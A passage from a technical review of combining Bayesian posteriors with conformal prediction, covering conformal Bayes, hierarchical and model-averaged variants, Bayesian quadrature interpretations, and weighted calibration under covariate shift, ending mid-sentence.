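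Importance sampling fails if a few draws carry nearly all the weight. Fong and Holmes expect this to happen less here than in leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes a case by dividing by its likelihood and can therefore produce very large weights. The add-one-in weights are proportional to the likelihood, which usually has an upper limit. The approximation may still fail when the added case would move the posterior a long way, as an input far from the training data can in a regression. It is therefore least reliable for unfamiliar cases.

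A Bayesian model also avoids a common mistake in full conformal prediction. Developers often tune a setting, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights, on the n labelled examples and then hold it fixed while they try candidate labels for the new case. Because the tuning leaves out the new case, the n + 1 scores are no longer exchangeable. If the model has a prior on the setting, the reweighting updates the setting along with the other parameters for each candidate label.

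### Coverage, width and run time

Fong and Holmes tested the method on data from 442 people with diabetes. They fitted a linear regression that used ten measurements per person to predict how far the disease had progressed, with the outcome rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. They set the target coverage at 80% and averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test data. They tried two priors for the noise level, a reasonable one and one heavily concentrated near 0.02, far below the real level of about 0.7. The comparison methods used the lasso, a non-Bayesian linear regression, with absolute errors as scores.

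| Method | Coverage | Width | Seconds after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible interval, reasonable prior | 80.6% | 1.84 | 0.49 |
| Conformal Bayes, reasonable prior | 80.8% | 1.87 | 0.70 |
| Credible interval, bad prior | 56.3% | 1.14 | 0.37 |
| Conformal Bayes, bad prior | 80.9% | 1.87 | 0.67 |
| Split conformal, lasso | 81.6% | 1.95 | 0.07 |
| Full conformal, lasso | 80.8% | 1.86 | 11.5 |

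The Bayesian times exclude 22 to 27 seconds of MCMC. The full lasso took 11.5 seconds with a penalty chosen in advance. Choosing the penalty again for every candidate would have taken about 17 minutes.

The conformal step fully corrected for the bad prior and had almost no downside when the prior was good. But using the posterior density gave intervals no narrower than full conformal prediction with the lasso's absolute errors. A normal model with constant noise fits the diabetes data fairly well, and under such a model, ranking outcomes by density is nearly the same as ranking them by distance from the prediction. On Boston house prices, where the errors have heavy tails, the credible interval was too wide, with 86.0% coverage and a width of 1.35. Conformal Bayes reduced the width to 1.12, with 80.0% coverage.

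Exact coverage can be a poor goal in classification. In a test on breast tumours, the Bayesian sets contained the right label 99.0% of the time. Conformal Bayes lowered this to 81.2%, mainly by returning an empty set for 18.6% of cases, although the underlying classifier was usually right. A doctor who gets an empty set learns only that the case is unusual, and Fong and Holmes suggest reporting the Bayesian probability instead.

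They also propose using the gap between the credible and conformal intervals as an informal check on the model. In the diabetes example with the bad prior, the credible interval was about 40% narrower than the conformal one, a clear sign of a problem. The check applies only to cases similar to the labelled ones.

### Patients exchangeable only within a hospital

Data from several hospitals are rarely exchangeable as a whole. Patients at one hospital may stay longer or vary more than those at another, but the order of records within each hospital may not matter. Statisticians call this partial exchangeability, and hierarchical Bayesian models have the same structure. Each hospital j has its own parameters θⱼ, and all the θⱼ come from a common distribution whose parameters the model also estimates. The estimates for a hospital with few records therefore also draw on data from the others.

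Fong and Holmes compute the densities from the whole hierarchical model but rank the new patient only against patients from the same hospital:

pⱼ(y) = (number of the nⱼ + 1 densities in hospital j that are no higher than the candidate's) / (nⱼ + 1).

Given the data from the other hospitals, the nⱼ + 1 patients in hospital j are still exchangeable, and the model treats them symmetrically. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α within each hospital, and the developers can choose a different α for each one.

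A simulation with five groups of ten cases shows the effect of the separate ranking. The model assumed one noise level for all groups, but the true levels differed. The target coverage was again 80%.

| Group | True noise (standard deviation) | Credible interval: coverage | Width | Conformal Bayes: coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 82.6% | 3.65 | 78.6% | 4.01 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 52.2% | 3.61 | 81.2% | 7.27 |
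| 3 | 0.76 | 97.4% | 3.59 | 82.4% | 2.28 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 100.0% | 3.57 | 83.6% | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 82.6% | 3.61 | 79.6% | 3.47 |

The credible intervals had 83.0% coverage over all groups together, so checking the average would not have revealed a problem. When the noise really was the same in every group, both methods had close to 80% coverage, but the conformal intervals were 13% wider because each group's threshold was learned from ten cases.

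Small groups limit the method more severely. The hierarchical model shares information about the parameters across groups, but the ranking uses only cases from the same group. With four labelled cases in a group, any α below 0.2 gives a set that contains every possible outcome. In a survey of radon levels in 919 Minnesota homes, about half of the 85 counties had four measurements or fewer.

A hospital with no labelled patients is a new group, which the theorem doesn't cover. The hierarchical model can still make a prediction by drawing the new hospital's parameters from the common distribution. A conformal guarantee would need a further assumption, such as exchangeability between the hospitals themselves, and Fong and Holmes left that case to future work. They also warn that exchangeability seems like such a weak assumption that people may apply the method without questioning it.

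### Why the density is a good score

Hoff (2023) proved that a version of the posterior predictive density is the best choice of score in a specific sense. As Deliu and Liseo set out the result, the size of a method's sets is averaged first over data from a distribution P_θ and then over the prior π:

R_π(C) = ∫ E_θ[size of C] π(dθ).

Hoff's set has coverage of at least 1 − α for every distribution in the family. Among all methods whose coverage is at least as high as its own for every distribution, it has the smallest R_π.

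The reasoning is easiest to follow for outcomes without inputs. Suppose someone reveals the n + 1 outcomes but not which of them is the new one. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be new, so a method with 90% coverage may rule out one in ten. Let m be the model's density for a whole data set, averaged over the prior. Allowing yᵢ to be the new outcome adds to the average set size in proportion to m(the other n outcomes), because those are the data on which the method would then have to include yᵢ. Since

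m(all n + 1 outcomes) = m(the other n) · p(yᵢ | the other n),

and the left side is the same for every i, the outcomes that add most to the size are those with the lowest p(yᵢ | the other n). The method should rule these out first.

The theorem requires the unordered data to contain all the sample's information about the distribution. It also requires the family of distributions to be rich enough that the only bounded function of the unordered data with mean zero under every member is zero itself. This property, called completeness, prevents a method from gaining by covering too little for some collections of outcomes and too much for others. It holds, for example, for the family of all distributions with a density on the real line.

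The optimal score is also a leave-one-out density, which predicts each case from the other n, whereas Fong and Holmes use a density that includes the case itself. The two give identical sets in the normal model above, but Deliu and Liseo show that they can differ in a binomial model. The leave-one-out version needs a separate set of weights for every labelled case and every candidate. Computing these weights requires dividing by a likelihood, which causes the instability that Fong and Holmes wanted to avoid.

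The set is smallest on average over data that the prior would generate. For the hospital that expected stays of 20 days, this optimal procedure produced a set 13 days wide. The theorem's guarantee about size may not hold when the prior or the model is wrong, and its coverage guarantee assumes that all the data are exchangeable.

### The split version

Split conformal prediction avoids the repeated reweighting. It fits the posterior to the training data once, then uses −p(y | x, D_train) as the score in the usual split procedure. Angelopoulos and Bates had already described this method in their tutorial when Deliu and Liseo wrote in 2025 that they knew of no earlier work on a Bayesian split method.

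The split version also depends less on a good posterior. The densities are fixed before calibration starts, so a crude posterior approximation, such as dropout or a last-layer Laplace fit, changes the size of the sets but not the guarantee. The full version uses draws from a posterior fitted without the new case, and it treats that case the same as the others only if the draws are reweighted accurately.

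A density cutoff doesn't directly give the ends of an interval, so the developer has to search a grid of outcomes. Deliu and Liseo therefore also consider the distance from the posterior predictive mean, which does give an interval directly, and a score based on posterior quantiles, which can give a lopsided interval. They compared these scores in a simulation with 20 observations, each a count of successes in 20 trials with a success probability of 0.7. All the conformal versions reached the 90% target. The scores performed similarly, except that the quantile score was more conservative. The split conformal sets were somewhat larger and more variable than the full conformal ones.

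An ordinary credible set did as well in that simulation, because its prior was a standard choice that gives nearly correct coverage in this model. With strong priors centred far from 0.7, the credible set's coverage fell below 90%, while the conformal sets kept their coverage by becoming wider.

### Averaging over several models

A modeller with several candidate models might want to pick the one with the narrowest sets, but choosing it on the same data can break the symmetry between the labelled cases and the new one. Bhagwat, Jiang and Kong (2025), in *CBMA*, combine the models within a single score instead. CBMA stands for conformal Bayesian model averaging. For models M₁ to M_K, the score of case i is

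Σₖ P(Mₖ | all n + 1 cases) · pₖ(yᵢ | xᵢ, all n + 1 cases),

where pₖ is the predictive density under model k. This is the posterior predictive density of a larger Bayesian model that treats the choice among the K models as one more unknown. It is symmetric in the n + 1 cases, so the usual guarantee applies. To avoid refitting, the method multiplies each model's posterior probability given the n labelled cases by the density that this model gives to the candidate, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

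Bhagwat and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions and if the true model is on the list, the average size of the sets approaches that of conformal Bayes under the true model as n grows. If the true model is not on the list, the weight concentrates on the model closest to the truth, which may still be far from it.

CBMA's measured gains over conformal Bayes with a single model are small. In one simulation, the noise increased with the input and none of the 11 candidate models was correct. With a total sample of 100 and a target coverage of 80%, CBMA's intervals had an average width of 2.634, compared with 2.667 to 2.705 for the single-model versions, with standard errors of about 0.09. CBMA's coverage was 79.2%, slightly lower than that of any single-model version. Model averaging without the conformal step gave a width of 3.122 and coverage of 83.1%, so the conformal step accounts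 for most of the reduction in width. CBMA has a clearer advantage over merging finished intervals by majority vote, which produced intervals 8% to 15% wider on samples of California house prices.

### Outcomes with two peaks

The shape of the posterior matters most when the outcome has several separate likely values. Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026) simulated such a case in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection*. The outcome was the input plus either 0 or 4, with equal probability, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. An interval that covers both peaks must include the nearly empty stretch between them, but a set defined by a density cutoff leaves it out.

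Bayesian Conformal Prediction (BCP) is a split conformal method with a stricter guarantee than marginal coverage. It aims for coverage of at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the calibration set. In the experiments, α and β were both 0.2, so at least 80% of calibration sets should lead to at least 80% coverage. The comparison included conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which estimates a lower and an upper quantile and moves both by a calibrated amount, and Snell-HPD, which combines density-shaped sets with an earlier threshold rule by Snell and Griffiths.

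| Method | Mean size | Coverage | Share of trials above 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, absolute errors | 4.82 | 76.0% | 0.32 |
| CQR | 4.67 | 80.0% | 0.44 |
| Snell-HPD | 2.06 | 82.1% | 0.78 |
| BCP | 2.07 | 82.6% | 0.80 |

The reduction from 4.82 to 2.07 comes from the shape of the sets. If the true distribution were known, an interval centred between the peaks would need a width of 4.67 for 80% coverage, while two separate pieces would need only 2.05 in total. Both density-based methods come close to 2.05. Their shares, 0.78 and 0.80, differ by much less than the standard error of 0.06.

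Despite its name, BCP has little to optimise when setting the threshold. A lower density cutoff always gives larger sets with higher coverage, so the best choice is the highest cutoff that meets the coverage requirement. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces to this rule with ordinary thresholds. Their extra computation, based on Bayesian quadrature, makes the estimate of the average set size more stable but does not affect the guarantee.

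The stricter guarantee also looks less secure on real data. In their version of the diabetes experiment with the reasonable prior, BCP's coverage averaged 80.1% over 50 splits, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. Unless the distribution was very lopsided, close to half of the splits must have had coverage below 80%, when the target is at most one in five. Chance variation in the test sets would explain some of the spread but not the low average. BCP's advantage over plain credible intervals is much clearer. Under the bad prior, BCP had 80.0% coverage, while the credible intervals had only 49.2%.

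### A shift that calibration had already seen

Wu and colleagues also report an experiment under distribution shift using ImageNet-A, which contains 200 classes of natural photographs that standard ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong. A network pretrained on ordinary ImageNet photographs extracted features from each image, and a small classifier with dropout, trained on those features, supplied the approximate posterior.

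| Method | Coverage (target 80%) | Mean number of classes in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 77.8% | 122.7 |
| Conformal Bayes | 79.3% | 123.1 |
| Snell-HPD | 80.0% | 40.3 |
| BCP | 80.0% | 40.3 |

The experiment used 2,000 training, 2,000 calibration and 3,000 test images in five random splits. The description implies that all three parts came from ImageNet-A. If so, the shift is between the network's pretraining images and the images in the experiment, and the calibration and test images are still exchangeable. The ordinary conformal theorem then predicts the coverage in the table, regardless of what data the network was pretrained on.

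The sets of about 40 classes therefore show that a good score remains useful when the features fit the task badly. Wu and colleagues confirmed that the score was responsible by switching to one based on the maximum softmax probability, which increased BCP's sets to 125 classes. Testing coverage under shift would have required calibrating on ordinary ImageNet photographs and testing on ImageNet-A, which the experiment did not do and the theorem does not cover. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantees rely on exchangeability and may degrade under severe shift.

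### What a better posterior changes under shift

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability whichever score it uses, including one built from a Bayesian posterior. A sceptic can fairly object that the combination guarantees coverage on familiar data, where it is easy to check a model anyway, but not on the unfamiliar inputs for which people wanted a posterior. Defenders can reply that actual coverage under shift still depends on the score, and that a good posterior can supply a better one.

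The two patient groups from the previous section, with noise levels of 1 day in A and 3 days in B, show how far this reply holds. Group A's share again falls from 90% at the first hospital to 50% at the second. The example assumes that the posterior predictive distribution is exactly right and that the calibration set from the first hospital is large. The third score in the table is the probability of the smallest HPD set that includes the outcome.

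| Score | Interval in A | Interval in B | Average width, first hospital | Coverage, first hospital | Coverage, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | ±1.93 | ±1.93 | 3.86 | 90% | 71% |
| Predictive density | ±1.78 | ±2.96 | 3.80 | 90% | 80% |
| Content of the HPD set | ±1.64 | ±4.93 | 3.95 | 90% | 90% |

The density score gives the narrowest sets at the first hospital, as expected from its optimality, partly because it covers only 68% of group B, where each extra percentage point of coverage requires more width than in the other group. Its overall coverage therefore falls when group B becomes more common. The third score, like the scaled residual score with the right noise levels, gives 90% coverage in both groups, but its sets are slightly wider at the first hospital. The score that gives the narrowest sets on the source distribution is therefore not the best protection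 against covariate shift, even with a perfect posterior.

With a perfect posterior, the conformal step adds nothing, because the plain 90% credible intervals do just as well. The conformal step helps if the model's error is the same everywhere. For example, if the model puts the noise at half its true level in both groups, the credible intervals cover only 59% of patients at either hospital. Conformal calibration at the first hospital with the third score doubles the width of the intervals, which restores 90% coverage at both hospitals. In this case the combination does better than either the posterior alone or conformal prediction with absolute errors.

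The correction doesn't carry over if the model is wrong in a way that is hard to detect in the calibration data. If the model assumes the same noise in both groups, all three scores rank outcomes by absolute error, and coverage at the second hospital returns to 71%. A posterior can also be wrong only where there are no calibration data. For the straight line fitted to 1,000 points of y = x² between 0 and 1, a 90% conformal set based on the posterior density has the promised coverage on new points from that range. At x = 3, the set runs from about 2.71 to 2.95, but the true value is 9.

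## Reading conformal prediction as Bayesian inference

The methods in the previous section put a Bayesian model inside a conformal procedure. A more ambitious idea is that the conformal step is already Bayesian inference with an unstated prior. If so, a conformal threshold would support a probability statement about the calibration set actually collected, and later evidence could update that statement like any posterior. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) derives the standard conformal rules from a Bayesian argument. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) argues that conformal prediction is not Bayesian inference and sets out several differences between them.

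### Expected loss as an area

Suppose every prediction set has a loss, which is 1 if the set misses the true outcome and 0 if it contains it, or any other number up to a known maximum B. Let F be the distribution function of the loss for new cases, and let K(t) be its quantile function, the level that a share t of the losses do not exceed. The expected loss is the area under K:

L = ∫₀¹ K(t) dt.

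Bayesian quadrature estimates such an area by putting a prior on the unknown function, evaluating the function at a few points and averaging over the posterior. Here the calibration losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ are values of K, but the points tᵢ = F(ℓᵢ) at which K takes those values are unknown because F is unknown.

Snell and Griffiths handle the unknown shape of K by taking the worst case. A quantile function never decreases, so between two neighbouring positions it can't rise above the larger of the two losses, and beyond the last position it can't exceed B. Let ℓ₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ ℓ₍ₙ₎ be the losses in order of size, set ℓ₍ₙ₊₁₎ = B, and let u₁, …, uₙ₊₁ be the gaps between neighbouring positions, including the ends 0 and 1. Then

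L ≤ u₁ℓ₍₁₎ + … + uₙ₊₁ℓ₍ₙ₊₁₎.

The distribution of the gaps doesn't depend on F. If the losses are independent draws from a continuous F, each position F(ℓᵢ) is uniform between 0 and 1. The n ordered positions then have the constant density n!, and switching from positions to gaps keeps the density constant. Every way of dividing the interval into n + 1 parts is therefore equally likely. The gaps thus follow the Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, and each has an average length of 1/(n + 1).

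Take four calibration losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, with B = 1. If the gaps are 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the bound is 0.38. Drawing thousands of sets of gaps from the Dirichlet distribution gives a distribution for the bound, which Snell and Griffiths call L⁺. They use its 95% quantile as an upper limit on the expected loss.

### Recovering the conformal rules

Replacing every gap by its average length gives the mean of L⁺:

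E[L⁺] = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ + B) / (n + 1).

For the four losses, this is 2.2/5 = 0.44, compared with a plain average of 0.3. The difference comes from counting the unseen case as if it had the maximum loss.

In 2024, Angelopoulos, Bates and three co-authors extended conformal prediction to conformal risk control, which applies the same formula to losses other than a simple miss, such as the share of objects in a photograph that a list of labels leaves out. A parameter λ controls the size of the sets, and raising it must never increase the loss. The method picks the smallest λ for which the formula gives at most α. The expected loss is then at most α if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases.

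Split conformal prediction is the case where a miss costs 1. If the threshold is the k-th smallest score, n − k calibration cases have a loss of 1 and the others have a loss of 0, so

E[L⁺] = (n − k + 1) / (n + 1) = 1 − k/(n + 1).

This is at most α when k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), which is the usual rule for choosing the threshold. Both methods therefore control the mean of L⁺ but not its spread.

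### How far coverage can stray from 90%

The spread matters because a hospital normally calibrates once and uses the same threshold for every patient. With 100 calibration scores and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 90.9, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score. The miscoverage, the share of new patients whose prediction sets exclude the true outcome, is the sum of the ten gaps above that score. A sum of j gaps out of n + 1 has a Beta(j, n + 1 − j) distribution, so the miscoverage follows Beta(10, 91). Its mean is 10/101, or 0.099, and its standard deviation is 0.03. For 90% of calibration sets, the miscoverage is between about 5.5% and 15%.

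The miscoverage exceeds 10% if the 91st score falls below the true 90% quantile, which happens when at least 91 of the 100 scores fall below it. Each score has a probability of 0.9 of falling below it, and the binomial distribution gives a 45% probability that at least 91 do. The table shows the effect of choosing a higher score as the threshold.

| Threshold | Average miscoverage | Calibration sets with miscoverage above 10% |
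|---|---|---|
| 91st score | 9.9% | 45% |
| 93rd score | 7.9% | 21% |
| 95th score | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| 96th score | 5.0% | 2.4% |

Holding miscoverage below 10% with 95% confidence therefore requires using the 96th score as the threshold, which makes the intervals about a fifth wider if the errors are normal. Collecting more data instead makes miscoverage vary less between calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration scores, miscoverage under the usual threshold has a standard deviation of only about 0.9 percentage points, but it still exceeds 10% for 48% of calibration sets.

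Snell and Griffiths tested their upper limit on two problems, with 10,000 random trials each. They allowed the expected loss to exceed its target in at most 5% of trials. In a simulation with ten calibration losses and a target of 0.4, the expected loss exceeded the target in 20.9% of trials with conformal risk control and 0.11% with their method. The average expected loss was 0.34 with conformal risk control and 0.18 with their method, so their limit was far more cautious than it needed to be. With so few losses, the worst-case assumption about the gaps raises the limit a lot.

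The other test was on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs that each show several kinds of object. The loss was the share of objects that the list of labels missed, and each trial used 1,000 calibration images.

| Method | Trials above the target loss | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.8% | 2.93 |
| Their method, 95% limit | 5.1% | 3.04 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | 0.0% | 3.57 |

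Risk-controlling prediction sets, an earlier method, also limit how often the target is exceeded, but they use a general inequality for averages of bounded quantities. They required 22% more labels than conformal risk control, while using the Dirichlet distribution instead of the inequality required 4% more.

None of this protects against distribution shift, and Snell and Griffiths state that their guarantees fail if new data come from a different distribution. In the two-hospital example, an interval calibrated at the first hospital misses 29% of patients at the second. Under Beta(10, 91), miscoverage of at least 29% has a probability of about one in a million.

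### Intervals that change with the mix of inputs

Datta and colleagues argue that conformal prediction is not identical to Bayesian inference. They start from a requirement they call conditional extensionality. If two settings have the same distribution of the outcome given the input, the prediction for a given input should be the same in both. They prove that split conformal prediction can violate this requirement.

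In their example, the input x lies between 0 and 1, and the outcome is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1 + x. In one setting x is uniformly distributed, and in the other it follows a Beta(2, 5) distribution, which favours small values. With absolute errors as scores and a large calibration set, the 90% interval at every x is ±2.51 in the uniform setting and ±2.13 in the Beta setting. A team that calibrated in the Beta setting and reused the interval in the uniform setting would get 84% coverage, even though the relation between inputs and outcomes had not changed.

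The theorem shows that such cases exist, but it doesn't cover every conformal method. For example, dividing each error by 1 + x gives intervals of ±1.64(1 + x) in both settings. A Bayesian model that wrongly assumed the same noise everywhere would be just as sensitive to the inputs as the absolute-error score, and its large-sample intervals would again be ±2.51 and ±2.13.

### Equal probabilities for every gap

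The other main objection concerns attempts to turn conformal ranks into a probability distribution. Datta and colleagues trace this idea to the fiducial argument that R. A. Fisher put forward in 1930 as a way to get probabilities from data without a prior. It starts from a pivot, a quantity whose distribution is the same for every value of the unknown parameter. For normal data with a known standard deviation σ, one pivot is

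(Yₙ₊₁ − Ȳ) / (σ√(1 + 1/n)),

which is always standard normal. Fisher's step was to insert the observed average Ȳ and read the result as a distribution for the next outcome. For the four hospital stays of 2, 3, 5 and 6 days with σ = 2, this gives a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 2.24, exactly the posterior predictive distribution under a flat prior. Outside such favourable cases, fiducial and Bayesian answers can differ.

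The pivot in conformal prediction is the rank of the new score. Harold Jeffreys used ranks in a similar way in 1939. Given two observations, he assigned equal probabilities of 1/3 to the third falling below both, between them or above both. Fisher objected that this was not a proper probability statement. Arthur Dempster and Bruce Hill later developed the idea for n observations, assigning probability 1/(n + 1) to each of the n + 1 gaps. For the four patients, the next stay would have a 20% chance of being under 2 days, a 20% chance of being between 2 and 3 days, and so on.

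Exchangeability makes every rank equally likely before anyone sees the data. Hill's rule is stronger because it keeps the probabilities equal after the values are known. Datta and colleagues show that no ordinary exchangeable probability law satisfies the rule for every n. They present this as a problem that arises over a sequence of predictions, but a short argument shows that it already arises with one past observation.

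Let Y₁ be the past observation and Y₂ the next one. The rule requires Y₂ > Y₁ to have probability 1/2 whatever the value of Y₁, so for any number c,

P(Y₁ ≤ c and Y₂ > Y₁) = ½ P(Y₁ ≤ c).

By exchangeability, the same holds with the two observations swapped. Adding the two equations gives

P(the smaller of Y₁ and Y₂ is at most c) = P(Y₁ ≤ c).

The smaller value is at most c when Y₁ ≤ c and also when Y₂ ≤ c < Y₁, so the second event must have probability zero for every c. Whenever Y₂ < Y₁, some rational number c lies between them. There are only countably many rational numbers, and in ordinary probability theory the union of countably many events of probability zero also has probability zero. The event Y₂ < Y₁ would therefore have probability zero, which contradicts its probability of 1/2.

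Hill avoided the contradiction by using finitely additive probabilities, which don't have to satisfy the rule about countably many events. According to Datta and colleagues, Lane and Sudderth proved in 1975 that these probabilities give some event an overall probability clearly below its probability in each of an exhaustive list of cases. Someone who accepts bets at all these odds can lose money whatever happens.

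None of this affects the coverage of a conformal set, as Datta and colleagues stress. It matters when the set is used in later stages as a description of what is known. Suppose a bed manager receives a 90% conformal interval for the length of a patient's hospital stay, then learns that the patient has a test result shared by one patient in five. With a predictive distribution that includes the test, the manager could condition on the result. The conformal guarantee allows all the misses to fall among patients with that result, so their coverage could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Datta and colleagues therefore recommend passing a full predictive distribution between stages and using conformal calibration as a final check. This keeps the probabilities consistent with one another, but they still depend on the model being right.

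Their two remaining theorems are less informative. One states that a conformal method turned into a predictive distribution coincides with Bayesian prediction only on a topologically small set. The proof uses only the fact that the conformal method discards some information about the past data. Bayesian predictions for exchangeable data also discard some information, namely the order of the data, so the same proof would apply even if the two methods were identical. The other theorem shows that ranks alone can lose information needed for decisions. In their example, the ranks within a normal sample carry no information about its mean. But a conformal interval also uses the value of the threshold score, which carries such information in many applications.

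### Testing the Bayesian quadrature argument

The objection to Hill's rule applies to a central step in Snell and Griffiths' proof. They claim that L⁺ bounds the posterior distribution of the expected loss for every prior. Taking the worst case over the shape of K is valid, because the inequality holds for any positions. But the proof then treats the gaps as Dirichlet given the observed losses, and the lemma establishes that distribution only before the losses are observed. Once they are observed, the distribution of the gaps depends on the prior.

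Suppose a hospital fixes a threshold of 3 days in advance, and nine of its 100 calibration errors exceed it. L⁺ then follows Beta(10, 91), with a mean of 9.9%. A doctor's earlier experience suggests a miss rate of around 30%, and she gives that experience the weight of 20 patients, so her prior is Beta(6, 14). Her posterior is Beta(15, 105), with a mean of 12.5%. This exceeds the supposed upper bound of 9.9%, although her prior is ordinary and allows any miss rate between 0 and 1.

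With a uniform prior, the posterior would be Beta(10, 92), which is almost the same as the distribution of L⁺. A prior that acts like one earlier miss and no earlier success would match it exactly, but that prior is improper, meaning its total probability is infinite. Taking the Dirichlet distribution as the posterior for every set of losses would give each gap an expected probability of 1/(n + 1). This is Hill's rule, so no proper prior can justify the step in general.

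The calculations for split conformal prediction don't depend on this step. A binomial argument that needs no prior shows that the 96th score keeps miscoverage below 10% for at least 95% of calibration sets. For other losses, the experiments are consistent with a similar long-run guarantee, but the posterior argument doesn't prove one. Snell and Griffiths quote E. T. Jaynes's example of an astronaut who wants to know about this spacecraft, not an imaginary population of similar ones. Their method limits the share of bad calibration sets instead of averaging over all sets, which is an improvement. But the calibration sets are still an imaginary population, and a probability for the one at hand requires a prior.

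### What each prediction is calibrated on

Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2017), in *Conformal predictive distributions with kernels*, call a predictive distribution calibrated in probability if 10% of outcomes fall below its 10% point, 20% below its 20% point, and so on. Bayesian, fiducial and conformal predictions can all have this property, and the paper places them on a single scale according to how much can be held fixed when checking for it.

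| Prediction | Assumption | Calibrated given |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | A full probability model, including the prior | All past data and the new input |
| Fiducial | A parametric family, but no prior | Some features of the data, called invariant events |
| Conformal | Independent data from one unknown distribution | Nothing; calibration is an average over past data and new cases |

An invariant event depends only on features that the model's symmetry leaves unchanged, such as the differences between observations in a model where the parameter shifts all the outcomes together. Vovk and colleagues left the precise statements and proofs of this ordering to later work, but the ordering helps explain the dispute. Snell and Griffiths want a statement about one calibration set, which is at the Bayesian level of the scale, while their only assumption is about how the data are sampled.

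Conformal methods can produce a distribution as well as a set. A conformal predictive distribution ranks each candidate outcome among the past ones. The rank gives a range for the probability that the next outcome falls below the candidate, and a random number picks the exact value within that range. For the four hospital stays, the estimated probability that the next stay is below 4 days is a random number between 2/5 and 3/5. The randomness makes the calibration exact on average, but the result is still not a conditional probability given those four stays.

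### Agreement in large samples

The gap between the two approaches often closes as data accumulate. If the doctor's hospital had 900 misses among 10,000 calibration errors, her posterior mean would be 9.04%, and the mean of L⁺ would be 9.01%. The Beta distribution of coverage also narrows, so the coverage from one particular calibration set comes close to the guaranteed average.

Agreement between the prediction sets themselves requires stronger conditions. Suppose the posterior predictive distribution approaches the true one, and the score is the content of the HPD set, as in the previous section. At every input, these scores become uniform between 0 and 1, so the conformal threshold for 90% coverage approaches 0.9, and the conformal set approaches the 90% credible set. With the density itself as the score, the two sets also converge when there are no inputs, but not in general, as the intervals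 for patient groups A and B showed.

If the model is wrong, Bayesian and conformal prediction sets can converge to different limits as the amount of data grows. The source distribution determines both limits, so even perfect agreement between them is no evidence about a different target distribution.

### Conformal sets for posterior draws

Conformal prediction can also be used within Bayesian statistics. Some models have parameters so complex that even a good sample from the posterior is hard to summarise. A clustering model, for example, gives a posterior over all the ways of dividing patients into groups. These divisions have no natural order, so there is no obvious way to form a credible interval.

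Bariletto, Ho and Rinaldo (2025), in *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models*, treat the posterior draws as data and predict where the next draw will fall. They split the draws into a training set θ₁, …, θ_S and a calibration set, and score a candidate θ by its closeness to the training draws:

s(θ) = (1/S) Σₜ exp(−γ D(θ, θₜ)),

where D measures how different two parameter values are and γ sets how quickly closeness fades with distance. High scores indicate typical values here, so the 90% region leaves out candidates that score lower than about nine tenths of the calibration draws. On average over calibration sets, the region holds at least 90% of the posterior probability, whatever the shape of the parameter space. As the number of draws grows, the score can approach a smoothed posterior density, which links these regions to highest-density sets.

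In a test on 100 simulated points from three clusters, with 5,000 training and 1,000 calibration draws, the highest-scoring draw merged two of the clusters. Yet divisions into three clusters had more posterior probability than divisions into two, so a single best division can hide uncertainty about the number of clusters. The same ranking by score gives a p-value for any proposed division, so a researcher studying patients can check whether it is plausible under the posterior that they all belong to one group.

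Exchangeability is much easier to ensure here than with patients from two hospitals. Independent draws from the same posterior are always exchangeable, and generating more takes only computing time. MCMC draws depend on earlier ones, so Bariletto and colleagues keep only widely spaced draws. Shuffling the draws also makes them exchangeable, but the guarantee then applies to another draw from the shuffled MCMC output, not to an independent draw from the posterior.

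Bariletto and colleagues state that coverage in this setting means only posterior probability. If the clustering model is wrong, or describes patients unlike those at a new hospital, the region still holds 90% of the posterior on average, but the true grouping may well lie outside it.

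## Weaker assumptions in place of exchangeability

Shuffling makes posterior draws exchangeable, but not patients from two hospitals. A method calibrated at one hospital and used for prediction at the other needs a different assumption about how the two distributions are related. These assumptions range from an exact density ratio to only a limit on the size of the shift. Vaguer assumptions generally lead to larger prediction sets or weaker guarantees.

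### Weighting by a known density ratio

Under covariate shift, the calibration set holds too many of some kinds of patient and too few of others. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to correct for this when the developer knows the density ratio w(x). For a new input x, calibration example i gets the weight

pᵢ(x) = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

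The remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to an infinite score that stands in for the new case's unknown score. The threshold is the smallest score for which the scores at or below it have a total weight of at least 1 − α. If w is constant, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

The proof changes the rank argument in one place. Suppose someone reveals the n + 1 cases but not which of them is new. If case i is the new one, the joint density of the data is the product of all n + 1 source densities, multiplied by the target density of case i over its source density. That last ratio equals w(xᵢ), because the distribution of the label given the input is the same in both places. The product is the same for every i, so

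P(case i is the new one | the n + 1 cases) = w(xᵢ) / Σⱼ w(xⱼ).

Under exchangeability, this probability was 1/(n + 1). Marginal coverage on the target is again at least 1 − α, however bad the model is.

In the example with patient groups A and B, group A makes up 90% of patients at the first hospital and 50% at the second. The weights are therefore 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for group A and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for group B. In a large calibration set, each group has half the total weight. The threshold rises from 1.93 days to about 3.85, which restores 90% coverage at the second hospital. That 90% is still only an average across the groups, since the new interval covers nearly everyone in group A and 80% of group B.

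Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

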